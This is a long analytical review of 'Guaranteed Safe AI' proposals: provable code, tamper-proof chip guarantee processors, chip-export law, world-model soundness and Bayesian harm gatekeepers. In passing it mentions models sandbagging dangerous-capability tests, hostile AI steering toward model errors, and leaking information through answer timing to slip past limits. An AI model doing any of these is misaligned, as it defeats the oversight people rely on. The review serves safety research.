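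The rule would also exclude most current AI systems in their present form. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that proven programs will generally not be neural networks, because large networks look too messy to verify. They would use networks to discover algorithms, then have AI rewrite what the networks have learned as ordinary code with a proof. They don't expect this to reduce performance, because they think the advantage of neural networks lies in learning algorithms rather than running them. Another commenter thought that a rule of this kind, applied to every dangerous use, would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Nobody can settle this disagreement until someone converts a leading model, or a large part of one, into code that performs just as well.

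### The comparison with drug approval

Tegmark and Omohundro model their proposal on drug approval, which gives the industry a reason to spend heavily on clinical trials. They want to put the same pressure on AI developers by requiring whoever sells the technology to show that it is safe. The law would require makers of powerful hardware to install the check. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) proposed that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

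The comparison with drug approval works well for who should carry the burden of proof, but less well for the kind of evidence required. A clinical trial is a test on a sample of patients, and Tegmark and Omohundro hold that passing tests is never enough to show that an AI system is safe. Drug regulators also use judgement. They may accept serious side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill. A chip applies its contract as written, so people have to make all such judgements when they write or revise it.

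Automatic enforcement does have advantages. Nobody can bribe a proof checker, and a rich company cannot simply break the rule and pay the fine. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that companies will capture the governments that regulate them. With automatic enforcement, a company would gain much more by influencing the people who write the contracts than by influencing inspectors.

### Does Gödel's theorem make this the only path?

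Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is probably the only way to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. Their argument rests on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement cannot be proved from a set of axioms, it is false in at least one situation where those axioms are true. Because computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that any safety property that cannot be proved can be violated. A sufficiently powerful AI may discover how, and if it is malicious, it will then do so. They therefore argue that humanity needs technology that can be proved safe.

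They add that people need the proof itself, because an adversary can manipulate beliefs and fake other kinds of evidence. They think this would be worth a large share of the world's annual output, which they put at $105 trillion.

The first step is correct for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. For example, a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked and accepts either a coin or a push has only four cases, so it is possible to list what happens in each. If no sequence of these cases lets a person through without paying, the list amounts to a proof of that. Otherwise, it shows how a person could get through without paying.

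The argument fails when the axioms leave something out. Suppose a house is described by two axioms: the front door opens only with the key, and no stranger has the key. "No stranger can get in" can't be proved from these axioms, because they don't cover windows. Gödel's theorem implies that a stranger can get into some house that fits the axioms, but this house may have no open window, so the missing proof doesn't mean a burglar can get in. The owner could get a proof by adding an axiom that the door is the only entrance, but if the house does have an open window, it is unsafe even though the proof is valid.

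Axioms about computers often leave out physics. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), a list of suggested projects, Omohundro gives the example of memory chips packed so densely that using one part can alter data in another. A proof about ideal memory would not reveal this. He thinks a full solution will probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's more general worry that a safety proof may become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro answers that existing theory covers the conditions an adversary could plausibly create on Earth. Even if he is right, someone still has to turn that theory into a usable model of a particular device.

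A proof can also exist and be far too long to find. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits, so nobody can list them as we listed the turnstile's. Omohundro replies that a proof need not follow a system through every state, and his example is a weight on a spring. The weight has mass m, position x and velocity v, the spring has stiffness k, and the weight moves according to

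m × (acceleration) = −kx

The total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². Its rate of change is v × (m × acceleration + kx), which is zero because the bracket is zero. The energy therefore never changes, and x can never exceed √(2E/k) in either direction. The proof takes a few lines, and its result holds for all time. Omohundro proposes designing systems so that short proofs like this one exist, rather than verifying arbitrary systems. That is a good answer for a lock or a communication protocol that engineers design from scratch. It is less convincing for a trained neural network, and a commenter doubted that complex cognitive systems have such neat simplifications.

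Even a real flaw may be useless to an attacker. For example, somebody could open a lock protected by a secret 256-bit number by guessing the number, but an attacker who had made a trillion trillion guesses per second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than one in 10^35 of the possibilities. The contracts themselves rely on this kind of security, because they check digital signatures, and nobody has proved that the signatures in ordinary use are hard to forge. Omohundro is unhappy about this and says that mainstream cryptography has an unknown vulnerability to attack by powerful AI.

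Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't show that proof is the only path. The practical part of the argument, which resembles Ammann's case for proving security-critical software correct, is stronger. It is a good reason to want proofs where people can get them, but it doesn't rule out using other protections too.

### Chips that vouch for what they have done

A later design requires much less of the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports that ARIA commissioned, develops an idea of Dalrymple's. It proposes sealing each AI chip, or group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions passing in either direction. It can then sign trustworthy statements about what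 the chip has done, though these don't prove that the program is safe.

Suppose two countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. One of them trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which performs 10^15 operations per second. After 100 days the total is about 8.6 × 10^25. Each guarantee processor keeps its own count, and together they sign a statement that the total is below 10^26. The other country learns that its rival has kept to the limit, but not the exact total or anything about the model's design. If the countries have also chosen automatic enforcement, the chips stop the training run on day 116, when the total reaches the limit.

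Petrie and colleagues describe several other uses. The processors could confirm a chip's approximate location or confirm that a model scored below a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. They could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved devices with its safeguards in place. They could also require an unexpired licence for very large computations.

Guarantee processors could not determine what people intend to do with the results. If someone uses the chips to look for security flaws in a computer system, the processor cannot determine whether that person plans to repair or exploit them. Developers might also train a model to do badly on ability tests, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

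The rules would change through software updates. A guarantee processor could require a new update every three months, for example, and block the AI chip if none arrived. The people who hold the signing keys decide what an update contains, so the choice of keyholders serves as a meta-contract. Petrie and colleagues allow the keyholders to be anyone from the chip's owner alone to a group of states acting together. In an international scheme, some important states or a large majority of members would have to sign, so even the most powerful country could not rewrite the rules by itself. A country able to make chips could still leave gradually by producing chips without the device.

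Combining shared keys with compulsory updates could be dangerous. If four of five states must sign every update, any two could refuse and stop everyone's chips within three months. The members could lengthen the interval between updates in advance, and Petrie and colleagues also consider irrevocably permitting some workloads. They would make the whole design open source so that each party could check it for hidden functions. Dalrymple (2025), in the talk *flexHEG*, likewise required that the hardware give nobody a covert way to spy on its owner. Devices that only issue reports would avoid the shutdown problem because they cannot stop anything.

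### Physical objections and the replies

Both designs depend heavily on a physical device that may belong to the person it is supposed to restrain, who could open the enclosure and interfere with it. The proponents would fit sensors that detect an intrusion and erase the device's secret keys, after which it can no longer sign anything. Petrie and colleagues add an option to destroy the AI chip too, by blowing microscopic fuses. These responses make tampering less rewarding, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an attacker could trigger them deliberately to disable someone else's machines. They also list proving that the sensors detect every physically possible attack as an unsolved problem.

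The chip may also be flawed when it leaves the factory, by accident or through sabotage. Chip companies use formal verification, but Omohundro says they have concentrated on the digital circuits and paid less attention to other physical weaknesses. He and Tegmark propose secure factories, records of where each chip has been, and designs that make hidden changes easier to detect. These measures would help with new chips, but they would also require everyone to trust the factory.

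Any contract that depends on a location or a physical event can fail if its sensors are faulty or spoofed. The drone company's program could run in the wrong country if somebody fed the chip a false location. Tegmark and Omohundro propose comparing several sensors to find inconsistencies. This works well against random faults, but less well against an attacker who can spoof all the sensors in the same way.

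A larger difficulty is the hardware people already own, which has no such protection. Omohundro noted in 2024 that a small but capable open model could run on a $90 computer, and he expects the period before the world replaces its old systems to be the most dangerous. He also expects large-scale replacement to begin only after AI-powered attacks have done serious damage, so he wants detailed plans ready by then. Petrie and colleagues have a narrower goal. They expect their devices to govern only the most computationally demanding AI, and would rely on intelligence agencies to deal with smaller stocks of unprotected chips. This goal is realistic about existing hardware, but it accepts that unproven programs could still run on some of it.

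Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. A flawless proof about a laboratory machine may not apply to the actual machine, which could have different wiring, a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. A chatbot accessed over the internet is even harder to check. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

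If the factory installs a unique signing key in each chip and the key never leaves it, a signed message shows which chip sent it, even over the internet. But the signature doesn't show that the factory built the chip according to the published design. To check that, Petrie and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor the factories and take apart a sample of finished chips. A random sample of 300 would include at least one faulty chip about 95% of the time if one chip in 100 were faulty, but only about 3% of the time if a saboteur had altered one in 10,000. Their plan is therefore largely consistent with Dickson's conclusion, though it would concentrate the most intensive inspection at the factory.

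### A bet about a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a provably unpickable mechanical lock. A lock is a good small test because it has few parts, familiar physics and no AI, but somebody still has to define picking. One commenter asked whether using an electronic key that adjusts its own shape would count as picking. Omohundro replied that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. He would also separate the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker could learn nothing about the correct key.

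Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper on Guaranteed Safe AI, offered to bet against the lock, and Ben Goldhaber accepted. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000. He wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has both produced a formally verified design with a proof that it resists mechanical picking and made at least three consistent copies. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, and Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail.

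At those stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9%. In a later comment, he put his probability below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. If the deadline passes without a lock, that will mainly show that nobody took up the project in time, and it will be little evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

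### What exists and what the law requires

Some of the components were already on the market when the proposals appeared. Apple's devices contain a protected area for secret keys, and Intel offers something similar. Several companies sell "confidential computing", in which a processor encrypts data while working on it and can report its security settings to another machine. Training a large model requires spreading the work across several chips. As of April 2025, Nvidia's version for AI chips did not yet support this, though Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would.

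Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of their device was feasible, but they expected strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor and rely on locks, seals and cameras. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofits and changes to the software of existing chips. Buyers may have commercial reasons to want such features. Ammann and Dalrymple write in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that a data centre could prove to its customers that nobody had altered or sabotaged their work. They call for a publicly backed research programme to develop the technology.

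The American Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China, would require something much simpler. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. The mechanism could be in the chip's hardware or software, but periodic inspections of the buyer's premises would also qualify. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first.

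The strictest option is for the chip to answer location signals from a trusted station. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station. This limit holds as long as nobody has copied the chip's secret key to another device.

The industry has publicly questioned whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Opponents also have a security argument,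 since any mechanism that reports on a chip from inside gives attackers another target. This concern appears in the title of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

On 8 December 2026, congressional negotiators released an annual defence bill that includes the act, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the bill. The committee's version of the act concerns where a chip is and who has it, and a chip in an approved data centre could still run any program its owner chose.

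## Can a model of the world be accurate enough?

A chip that checks proofs correctly can still run a dangerous program if the program's proof relies on a false description of the world. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore needs reliable world models. Several critics doubt that anyone can describe a city street or a human body well enough to prove anything useful about it.

### Six levels of world model

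Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5, according to how much safety each kind would provide if developers managed to build it. Imagine a robot cart that carries crates around a warehouse where people are also at work. (The cart and its figures are invented.)

At level 0, the cart has no world model and learns by trial and error. Its designers' assumptions about warehouses stay hidden in the training data. At level 1, a neural network trained on recordings of the warehouse predicts what will happen next. It may predict well, but nobody can read it to find out when it will fail. At level 2, machine learning generates many causal models, which set out what affects what, and gives each one a probability. People can test the result by checking that it gives a high enough probability to models scientists have already written, such as the standard equations for braking.

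At level 3, experts have read and approved the whole causal model. Level 4 adds a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the basic laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The rule "never order a speed above 1.5 metres per second" is at this level because it concerns only the controller's output, like the rule that Abs never returns a negative number. Such rules are very dependable, but following this one doesn't guarantee that the cart will avoid people.

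One system can combine several levels, with stronger models of its machinery than of the people around it. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues place these models at level 4 or 5, but level 3 seems to fit better, because engineers usually check their equations by experiment and don't prove that they follow from basic physics. For economies, ecosystems and other systems too complicated to model by hand, they propose having language models write the world model as a readable program, or having AI learn probabilities for many theories from data.

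### Allowing for too much

A sound abstraction is a simplified description of a system that never rules out anything the real system can do. Suppose the cart's model divides the warehouse floor into numbered squares and records only which square the cart is in. If the cart can get from square 7 to square 8 within a second, the model must list square 8 as a possible next position. If it also lists square 9, which the cart can't reach in time, the model is less useful but still sound. If it omits square 8, it is unsound, and someone could use it to "prove" that the cart stays out of a square it can enter.

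The definition is short if we leave out probabilities. Let f move the real system forward by one step, let g give the set of next positions that the simplified model allows, and let a turn a detailed state into a simplified one. The abstraction is sound if, for every detailed state x,

a(f(x)) is in g(a(x))

Whenever the real cart moves, the square it ends up in must already be on the model's list. If this holds for every step, it holds for any number of steps, so the real cart can never do anything the model rules out.

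The same idea allows a model to include people. Nobody can write an exact model of a warehouse worker, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a model would be an artificial general intelligence. They would instead give the model a set of actions the worker might take, without assigning probabilities to them, as with the drivers' override rates on the power grid. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism.

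Suppose the model assumes only that workers can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The cart travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs one second and 0.75 metres to stop. A worker can cover at most 2 metres in that second. If the cart starts to brake as soon as anyone is within 2.75 metres, it will stop before any worker can touch it, whatever the worker intends to do.

However, the cart will often stop for people who were never going to step in front of it. If the model also allows for workers running at 6 metres per second, the safe distance grows to 6.75 metres, and a cart in a busy warehouse might hardly move. Soares saw this difficulty in Dalrymple's original plan, where too broad a set of models would rule out every policy.

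Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, defends this approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She distinguishes accuracy from exactness. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and a safety proof may need only the upper limit.

It is much harder to limit what a persuasive AI system could get someone to do than to state a speed limit, and a commenter asked Ammann how she would produce a sound model of human psychology. Another commenter suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation by messages shorter than N bits, and letting the AI system communicate only one bit at a time. This builds on Ammann's proposal to require a proof that an answer is the only one that meets the specification, so that the system can choose only whether to give it. But the commenter admitted that nobody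 knows a safe value for N, and that the system might pass on extra information by varying how quickly it answers. The method also works only for problems with a single correct answer, which excludes most of what people use AI for.

### How small errors add up

Even careful modellers make mistakes, and a proof applies only as long as its model of the world is right. Dalrymple and colleagues use the formula (1 − ε)^n for the minimum probability that the model is still right after n steps, where ε is the largest chance that it goes wrong at any one step. The guarantee therefore weakens as the number of steps grows.

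In the earlier example, an ε of 0.001 left only about a 37% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance of staying safe over 10,000 steps, ε can be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/10,000), or about one in a million.

Stricter specifications require a far more accurate model. To keep the total risk below one in 10,000 over 10,000 steps, as the limit in Dalrymple's 2024 plan might require, ε would have to be about one in 100 million, even if the proof shows no risk within the model. To establish such a low error rate by observation with 95% confidence, engineers would need to watch about 300 million steps without seeing an error, which would take nine and a half years at one step per second.

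The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it counts every modelling error as a disaster, although many are harmless. Errors may also have a common cause. If there is a 0.1% chance that the engineers have the wrong figure for the cart's brakes, and no other source of error, the model is either wrong from the start or right throughout, so the chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps is 99.9% rather than the formula's 37%.

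Limiting each deployment to a short period, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, helps only if someone finds and corrects errors between deployments. If ε is 0.001, the system has about a 90% chance of staying safe for a period of 100 steps, but over ten such periods in a row it has the same 37% chance as before.

An adversary creates a worse problem, because ε has to cover the situations the system actually gets into. Suppose the model is wrong in one situation out of a million. If situations arise at random, ε is one in a million. But if a hostile AI system finds that situation and steers towards it, the chance of an error at that step is close to 100%.

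The same thing can happen without any hostility. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor and then finds a shortcut. The robot's model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has little data about it, and forklifts drive there. A system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward tends to find the places where its model is too optimistic.

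### Dickson's objections

In August 2024, Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs would not protect people from the most serious AI threats in the near term. His most basic objection is that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, where safety matters. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the design of an onboard computer system had no internal errors for any legal input. Their proof did not cover the descent, and a faulty transistor in the same computer could still have ruined the landing. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

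Dickson's other test case is driverless cars. Companies have spent heavily on them and lives are at stake, so carmakers would have a strong reason to prove that their cars will behave safely in the physical world if such a proof were possible. But sensors are noisy and miss things, learned components interpret what the sensors detect, and engineers may not know how many people and vehicles will be nearby. Carmakers formally verify some onboard components, but they don't prove that the car won't crash. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical behaviour will at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods.

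He adds that most of the threats people worry about are too complicated to model. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell of two billion atoms, and they chose an unusually simple cell to make this possible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating that many for a year would take almost 10^18 times as much computation, even if human cells were equally simple and never affected one another.

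A simulation also needs accurate starting conditions. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. A whole brain at the same level of detail would take 1.4 billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that even with a perfect knowledge of physics, we couldn't tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They would infer these facts from data and allow cautiously for what remains unknown. Dickson objects that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling and needs more than a footnote.

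### The replies on physics and cars

Omohundro replied, as he did about memory chips, that existing physics is enough. It covers energies of up to about 10^11 electronvolts, whereas breaking a chemical bond takes less than ten. He added that each branch of engineering has its own models and safety rules, backed by experiments, and that researchers have begun to translate some of them into languages a proof checker can read.

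A commenter objected that engineers use experiments to choose a different approximation for each purpose rather than deriving these models from basic physics, and that nobody has worked out how water freezes from the basic laws alone. Another commenter, who had worked on molecular simulations, thought that a computer with unlimited power would calculate the right freezing point from those laws, and that physicists generally know what each approximation leaves out. But this commenter probably agreed that none of this would make formal verification practical. Level 4 is therefore a distant goal for most systems, and level 3 is more realistic.

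Omohundro wants formal models of self-driving cars at every level, from software up to society, which is more modelling than Dickson thinks possible. The societal models would cover threats such as criminals, who might take control of many cars and block the roads. Manufacturers would then supply machine-checkable certificates that their cars meet the safety criteria.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving only that a car follows a set of driving rules in specified scenarios and a smaller set of safety rules outside them. As on the power grid, a monitor would check the proof's assumptions, and a simpler backup would take over if they failed. This guarantee is much weaker than a promise never to crash, and it largely avoids Dickson's objection, although engineers would still need to know when the car has left the specified scenarios.

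Dickson also thinks advocates hope to prove failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 framework calls for a measurable limit on risk, which need not be zero. That is a fair description of the framework, but Tegmark and Omohundro write in more absolute terms of ensuring that an artificial general intelligence "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

Ammann's distinction between accuracy and exactness is the best answer to the objection about initial conditions. The warehouse cart needs data about how far away a worker is, but not about the worker's brain, because a simple limit on speed covers everything the model leaves out. A virus is harder because somebody first has to find a limit that is equally simple and true.

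### What would a DNA machine have to prove?

Critics and supporters disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA to order, partly because supporters' claims differ greatly in strength. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would synthesise only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and that DNA machines would not operate without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI system that could verify whether any given sequence's risk of harmful applications is below a cautious limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

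In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that the Tegmark and Omohundro proposal would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He said that about 40% of the RNA in people is still unknown, and that biologists had only recently discovered that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut.

A commenter on Dickson's essay accused him of attacking a broader claim than his opponents had made. The commenter agreed that simulating whole bodies would be impossible, but wrote that the proposal was to answer narrower questions, and that its supporters had given the example of machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro wrote that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that no AI system could make the machine produce anything else. He denied that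 he and Tegmark had wanted an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe.

Dickson's reading of the papers is fair, because both contain the broad claim. But Omohundro's version is a better proposal, and Dickson's biological objection doesn't apply to it. A machine can compare a sequence with a list, or check the board's digital signature, without any model of the human body. An approved list is also safer than a list of banned pathogens, because it would block newly invented pathogens that a ban list would miss. Researchers would have to wait for permission to make anything new, though, and the board would still have to judge what is harmful without a proof.

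Ammann defends a stronger claim than Omohundro's. She argues that scientists could show that a virus cannot infect people without simulating anyone's body. They would model how each protein the virus can make interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair can get the virus into a cell, it can't cause an infection. For a virus with 30 proteins and 3,000 human surface proteins (both invented figures), this would take 90,000 small simulations. The test would err on the side of caution by also rejecting some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

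This example shows how a sound abstraction can make an impossible calculation much smaller, but the abstraction it uses isn't sound yet. Two viral proteins might do together what neither can do alone, and influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, which a list of bare proteins would omit. The test also covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA, in which case it wouldn't matter whether a virus could get in. Ammann's larger plan, which she accepts is beyond current abilities, would also have laboratories prepare antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein.

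### Does a world model only move the problem?

An approved list moves the hard question from a machine to a board of experts. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about world models in general. He says that someone who proves a system is safe in a model has "just moved it around a bit", because they now have to convince everybody that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, in which analysts list what might go wrong and ask directly why each failure would or wouldn't happen. He maintains a widely used tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its rules, and he isn't hostile to formal methods.

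Somebody still has to justify the model, but that can be easier than justifying the AI system directly. A capable AI system might behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a written model of a warehouse stays the same while people examine it. Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that developers could reuse the same specifications and verification methods for many AI systems instead of developing new ones for each. A verifier can also search a model for dangerous combinations of events that no analyst thought to list, but it can't find a danger that the model leaves out, so threat modelling remains useful for deciding what to include.

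In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds approved of monitoring systems for errors while they run, but added that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but the guarantee for the cart depends on nobody moving faster than 2 metres per second, so it makes sense to watch for people who do.

However, a monitor may detect a running worker too late. Ammann suggests a design in which engineers verify only that a simple backup controller can still recover the system after the next step or two. Before each movement, the cart would check that it could still stop safely afterwards. If it couldn't, the backup would take over immediately. The proof then has to cover only a second or two, and it starts each time from fresh measurements. But the design needs a state that is always safe to return to. Stopping is usually safe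 for a cart, but it can't undo the effect of a persuasive message that someone has already read.

Dalrymple and colleagues' most general defence is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. They also argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. This second claim goes too far. A farmer may have good reason to trust a fence that has held cattle for twenty years, even without a model of how cattle push against it. The farmer assumes that next year's cattle will be like last year's, which is a different assumption from those in an engineer's calculation, and possibly a safer one. Ammann more carefully says it isn't clear that Guaranteed Safe AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more contentious ones. Whether it does has to be settled case by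 case.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying AI systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, people should be able to build accurate models of it too. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the world is too chaotic to predict at all. But a defender needs to know more than an attacker, just as a homeowner has to know about every unlocked window and a burglar only one. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't read.

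### Where good enough models are within reach

Ammann herself limits the approach to well-understood fields that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour. She suggests using it for power grids, supply chains and research processes. She doesn't recommend it for problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. She also doesn't recommend it for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify safety formally.

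Large numbers of people can be easier to model than one person. Suppose 400,000 drivers each have a 10% chance of overriding a pause in charging, and they decide independently. The number who override will almost certainly be between 39,400 and 40,600. But a news report about a possible blackout could prompt half of them to override the pause at once. A grid model that assumed independence would miss this. A model that allowed any number of drivers to override would be sound, but it might force the operator to keep expensive power plants running.

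Recent methods for verified control also work best in stable, well-measured settings. Delgrange reviews methods that enforce safety while a system is still learning. They need an accurate model of the hazards or a complete set of equations, or else they don't scale to large problems, and in open-ended settings "such assumptions collapse". Researchers have trained world models and measured how far they differ from the real environment. But the measurements tend to overstate the difference, and they often assume that the system will keep visiting the same places.

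Delgrange proposes updating these measurements continuously, so that the verifier would not certify the warehouse shortcut until the robot had enough data about it. He would build on safe policy improvement, which keeps every model that fits the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one under all of them. This method works for small problems but needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to general ones. His paper is a research agenda, so it gives more reason to pursue the approach than to believe it is feasible.

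Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed, well-understood fields to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, such as verified software and better-protected power and water supplies, could together make it harder for a hostile person or AI system to cause a catastrophe. This is a plausible way to protect the world against dangerous AI systems, but it doesn't show that anyone can guarantee what a general-purpose system will do.

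Sound models are realistic for machines like the cart, which have simple mechanics, reliable sensors and a safe state to return to. Grids and supply chains are good candidates too, as long as the models allow for people acting together. The case for viruses is much less certain, but Ammann has turned it into a question biologists could investigate. There is no prospect yet of sound models of persuasion or of open-ended activity among people, and the only limit anyone offered in this exchange was a number of bits that nobody knows how to choose. Dalrymple's 2022 hypothesis, that people could build a model good enough to end the acute risk period, is therefore much more doubtful than the case for a verified cart or power grid.

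## Can a learned estimate of harm replace a proof?

In Bengio's approach, an AI system learns from data which theories of the world are plausible and how much weight each deserves. When another AI system proposes an action, the first uses those theories to estimate the chance of harm, and a gatekeeper blocks the action if that chance is above a limit. This approach doesn't require a sound model of persuasion or of a new virus, which nobody can yet write. It is level 2 on the six-level scale of world models.

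The weights follow Bayes' rule. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which represents how plausible it is before any data arrive. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The updated weights are the posterior.

### Three theories about a water tank

Suppose an AI system at a water company proposes cleaning a tank with a new chemical. The company will accept at most a 1% chance that somebody falls ill, and the data leave three plausible theories. (The example is invented.)

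| Theory | Weight | Chance of illness | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical breaks down completely | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| It sometimes leaves a residue | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| It reacts with the tank's lining | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

The last column adds up to 0.0077, the average chance of illness across the theories, so a gatekeeper that uses the average allows the chemical. But about two-thirds of that figure comes from the lining theory. If that theory's weight were 1.5% instead of 1%, the average would be just over 1% and the gatekeeper would reject the chemical.

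Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this situation to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. A majority could outvote the person who is right. Always following the most worried member would be safe, but some members are less credible than others. Under the paper's cautious rule, the gatekeeper therefore picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm, then uses that theory's prediction. For the tank, this is the lining theory, which puts the risk at 50%, so the gatekeeper refuses.

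The refusal protects the town if the lining theory is true. But the company gives up a cleaning method whose risk, by the system's weights, is 99% likely to be 2% or less.

More evidence can help. The company might test the chemical in a spare tank with the same lining. If a clean result has a 10% chance under the lining theory and a 90% chance under the other two, then getting one cuts the lining theory's weight to about 0.1% and the average risk to 0.33%. The cautious rule now uses the residue theory and still rules out the chemical, because that theory's 2% risk is above the limit. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They note that a simple theory might fit any amount of data and still label harmless actions as harmful, and they suggest that a mentor could show the system what harmless behaviour looks like.

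### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process. The theories must all differ from one another, and it must be possible to number them, although there may be infinitely many. The true theory, τ*, must be among them with a prior weight above zero, and the system must compute the posterior exactly. Then, with probability 1, the weight of the true theory approaches 1. There is also some number N such that, after N or more observations,

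P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D)

Here x is the proposed action and its circumstances, D is the data so far, and τ̃ is the theory that the cautious rule picks. The proof starts from the fact that, after enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. The product of weight and harm probability is at least as large for τ̃ as for the true theory. Since τ̃ has no more weight than the true theory, its harm probability must be at least as high.

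The theorem doesn't give a value for N, so the water company couldn't use it to find out whether it has enough data. The assumption of independence is also unrealistic for a system that acts, because its actions affect what it observes next.

Without independence, the true theory's weight may never approach 1. Bengio and colleagues show that it is still unlikely to fall far below its prior value. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that the weight never falls below δ times its prior value is at least 1 − δ. They explain this by imagining a share priced at 1 divided by the true theory's weight, which nobody can expect to profit from holding. With a prior weight of 1/4, the price starts at 4, so the chance that it ever reaches 80 is at most 4/80, or 5%. Otherwise, buying at 4 and selling at 80 would make money on average. The weight therefore stays above 1/80 with a probability of at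 least 95%.

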